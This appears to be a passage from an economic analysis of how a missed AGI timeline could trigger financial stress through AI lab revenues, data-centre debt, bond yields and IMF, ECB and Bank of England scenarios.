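1. A lab's revenue falls well short of its plan. Shares in its suppliers drop the same day, as they did on 4 December 2026.
2. Lenders charge more for new data-centre loans, or stop making them.
3. The lab can't raise as much as it wants and asks its suppliers to reduce or delay its contracts.
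4. Cloud companies with empty computers cut their rental prices and cancel orders for chips.
5. The companies with the most debt miss payments. Lenders then become wary of the whole industry, including businesses that are doing well.

An invented example shows why the last step could come quickly. Suppose a company borrows to build a data centre and rents it to a lab for $2 billion a year. After $0.3 billion in running costs and $1.5 billion in debt payments, it has $0.2 billion left. If the lab negotiates a 15% discount, the rent falls to $1.7 billion. That leaves $1.4 billion after running costs, $0.1 billion less than the company needs for its debt payments.

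Something like step 4 may have begun. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in a headline beside its story on OpenAI's cash burn. These could be early signs of weak demand, but rents for older chips also fall when better ones come out.

The hardest failure for the labs to explain away would be continued losses after AGI had arrived. Investors can tolerate years of losses if they believe AGI will eventually cover them, but once AGI existed, the labs would have nothing bigger to promise. Expert systems had a similar problem in the 1980s, when many of them worked but cost too much to maintain.

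### How much of the spending depends on AGI

In October 2025 Cahn wrote that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify the investments" that companies were proposing for the next decade. If Cahn is right, B in the formula is small compared with the amount already invested, and a failure to reach AGI would be ruinous.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst quoted by Milmo, disagrees. He compares the spending with oil and gas extraction, which costs about $600 billion a year, and argues that most companies are investing because AI will change advertising, search and software. He thinks generative AI matters a great deal even to someone who doubts that AGI will ever arrive.

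The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by 凤凰网, estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That is about 3.6% of the country's output each year, a bigger share than it spent on railways, electricity or the internet. For investors to recover $10 trillion over seven years with an 8% annual return, the data centres would have to earn about $1.9 trillion a year after running costs. Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, so the required earnings could be somewhat lower.

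OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualized revenue in July 2026. Even with the cloud companies' own AI revenue added, that is nowhere near enough, and Cahn is right that the plans depend on something much bigger. But $1.9 trillion is less than 2% of world output, and a machine able to do most intellectual work could be worth far more. AI that falls short of AGI might be enough if it took over a good part of programming, customer service and advertising.

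Cahn and Evans also seem to be talking about different money. Cahn's claim is about investments companies were proposing for the coming decade, while most of Evans's examples are existing businesses. If AGI looked unlikely, companies could cancel plans for 2031 and keep using the data centres they had built by 2026. Investment would still fall by a very large amount.

The bond market provides another kind of evidence. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AGI to bring explosive growth soon, they would save less and interest rates after inflation would be much higher. In a standard model, the interest rate is

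r = ρ + γ × g

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is expected growth, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the calculation for a ten-year bond goes like this:

1. Ordinary growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Explosive growth of 30% a year gives 31%.
2. At 3%, a dollar due in ten years is worth e^(−0.3) now, or 74 cents. At 31% it is worth e^(−3.1), or 4.5 cents.
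3. If investors see a 10% chance of explosive growth starting now, the dollar is worth 0.9 × 74 + 0.1 × 4.5, or about 67 cents. That is equivalent to an interest rate of 4.0%.
4. If they see a 30% chance, it is worth about 53 cents, equivalent to 6.3%.

On 4 December 2026, ten-year American government bonds yielded about 5%. Subtracting even 2% inflation leaves about 3%, the rate this model gives with no chance of explosive growth. If bond investors had thought that p was 0.3 and that AGI would immediately bring explosive growth, the yield should have been several points higher.

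This evidence suggests that a missed date would do less damage, because investors who never counted on AGI have less to be disappointed about. But it comes from buyers of government bonds, and buyers of OpenAI shares may be much more hopeful. AGI could also make a lab very profitable without raising growth to 30%. And the evidence is less clear than when Chow and colleagues first made their argument in 2023, because rates have risen a lot since. The Bank of England thinks demand for money to build data centres may be one reason for higher real rates worldwide, and the IMF (2025) had warned that the boom could have that effect. However, the Bank attributes most of the recent rise in British yields to energy prices and steady economic growth.

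### What official scenarios assume

The clearest numbers come from an October 2025 IMF scenario in which AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder, reducing global growth by 0.4% relative to the IMF's main forecast. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) explains that this could happen if AI companies' earnings didn't justify their share prices. It adds that American shares were worth 226% of the country's annual output, compared with 132% in 2001, so even a modest fall could make households spend noticeably less. If AI began to raise productivity as promised, global activity would be 0.3% higher.

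A year later the IMF considered a much worse outcome. 凤凰网 describes three scenarios from the autumn forecast, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026):

| Scenario | What happens to AI | What happens to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Widespread use raises productivity | Strong growth with little inflation |
| Delayed | AI works as promised, but chipmakers and others can't keep up with demand | Higher inflation and interest rates at first, with the productivity gains coming later |
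| Bad | AI falls short of expectations, or AI companies' profits do | Shares plunge, American investment and Asian exports fall, and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower |

The IMF stressed that the bad scenario was not a forecast and did not rank the three scenarios by likelihood. It expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027, so losing 1.3 points would leave 2.1%. Its main forecast already allows for the boom in demand for AI to moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

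Asia would be hit hard because it makes much of the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up a fifth. Kurtenbach reports that only 32 countries accounted for 95% of the world's growth, down from 54 in April. AI demand was one of the main reasons some countries were doing much better than others.

Only the bad scenario comes close to a missed capability promise, since it allows for AI itself to fall short. But it doesn't include a missed date for AGI, and it combines weak technology with weak profits, though the two would affect different companies in a different order. The 2025 scenario starts with a fall in share prices and doesn't depend on what AI can do.

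The two central banks have mostly described risks without estimating their cost. In November the Bank of England warned that AI companies could struggle to meet their financial commitments if investors lowered their expectations of future revenue. It hasn't tested how that would affect banks. In October it was still considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

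The November edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) names disappointing news about "the rate and form of AI adoption" as a possible cause of a fall in share prices. Such news would signal a missed economic promise rather than a missed capability promise. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes a vaguer warning from the same review that "a shift in the AI narrative" could make prices fall abruptly. A missed AGI date might count as such a shift, but almost any other bad news might too.

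The ECB has also considered the risk that AI works too well. In early 2026 investors worried that AI would make other companies' products obsolete, and software shares fell. The May edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes investors asking for their money back from American private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks and had lent heavily to software and AI businesses. Such funds can lose money if AI makes their borrowers' products obsolete. According to Pearl's *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers* (2026), Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, told the meeting in July that AI would affect financial stability whether it "overdelivers" or "underdelivers".

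### What would soften a fall, and what would make it worse

AI has many more funders now than it did in the 1960s. Three government agencies paid for most American machine translation research, and one report led all three to cut their funding. Today a lab can raise money from technology companies, investment funds, the stock market and lenders, who want different things and won't all lose interest at once. Hyperscalers also have profitable businesses, and Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the ratings agency Moody's, points out that they began the boom with plenty of cash.

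The labs also have paying users, and a delay in AGI would give those users little reason to leave. Their payments set a minimum for B, though that minimum could be far below a lab's present valuation.

Markets have already coped with one large fall. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week ending 20 November 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England found that some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, and that the fall had little effect on other markets. But prices partly recovered within days, so the episode is less informative about what would happen if they stayed low for a year.

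Companies are paying for the AI boom partly with debt, rather than entirely out of profits. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Many of these don't appear on their balance sheets, because the companies often set up separate businesses to build data centres and then promise to rent the buildings or guarantee the loans. A hyperscaler that seems able to stop spending at any time might therefore already be committed to years of payments.

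Some of the funders also depend on the same few customers. Oracle, a software and cloud company, has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, which is 40% of OpenAI's commitments if they total $750 billion. Milmo reports that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default has risen. Bader expects that if AGI doesn't arrive on time, losses could spread through several debt markets at once, from safe corporate bonds to high-risk loans, because companies are using all of them to pay for data centres.

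Circular deals make the connections tighter. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales that it funded itself, and those sales stop when the investment does. The ECB warns that such arrangements make it hard to tell how much real demand there is. Investors may therefore find out only after one of the companies has stopped paying.

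Governments may be less able to help than in earlier crises. The Bank of England notes that public debt is still rising around the world and that government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest level in almost two decades. A government that wanted to rescue lenders or replace lost investment would have to borrow at those rates.
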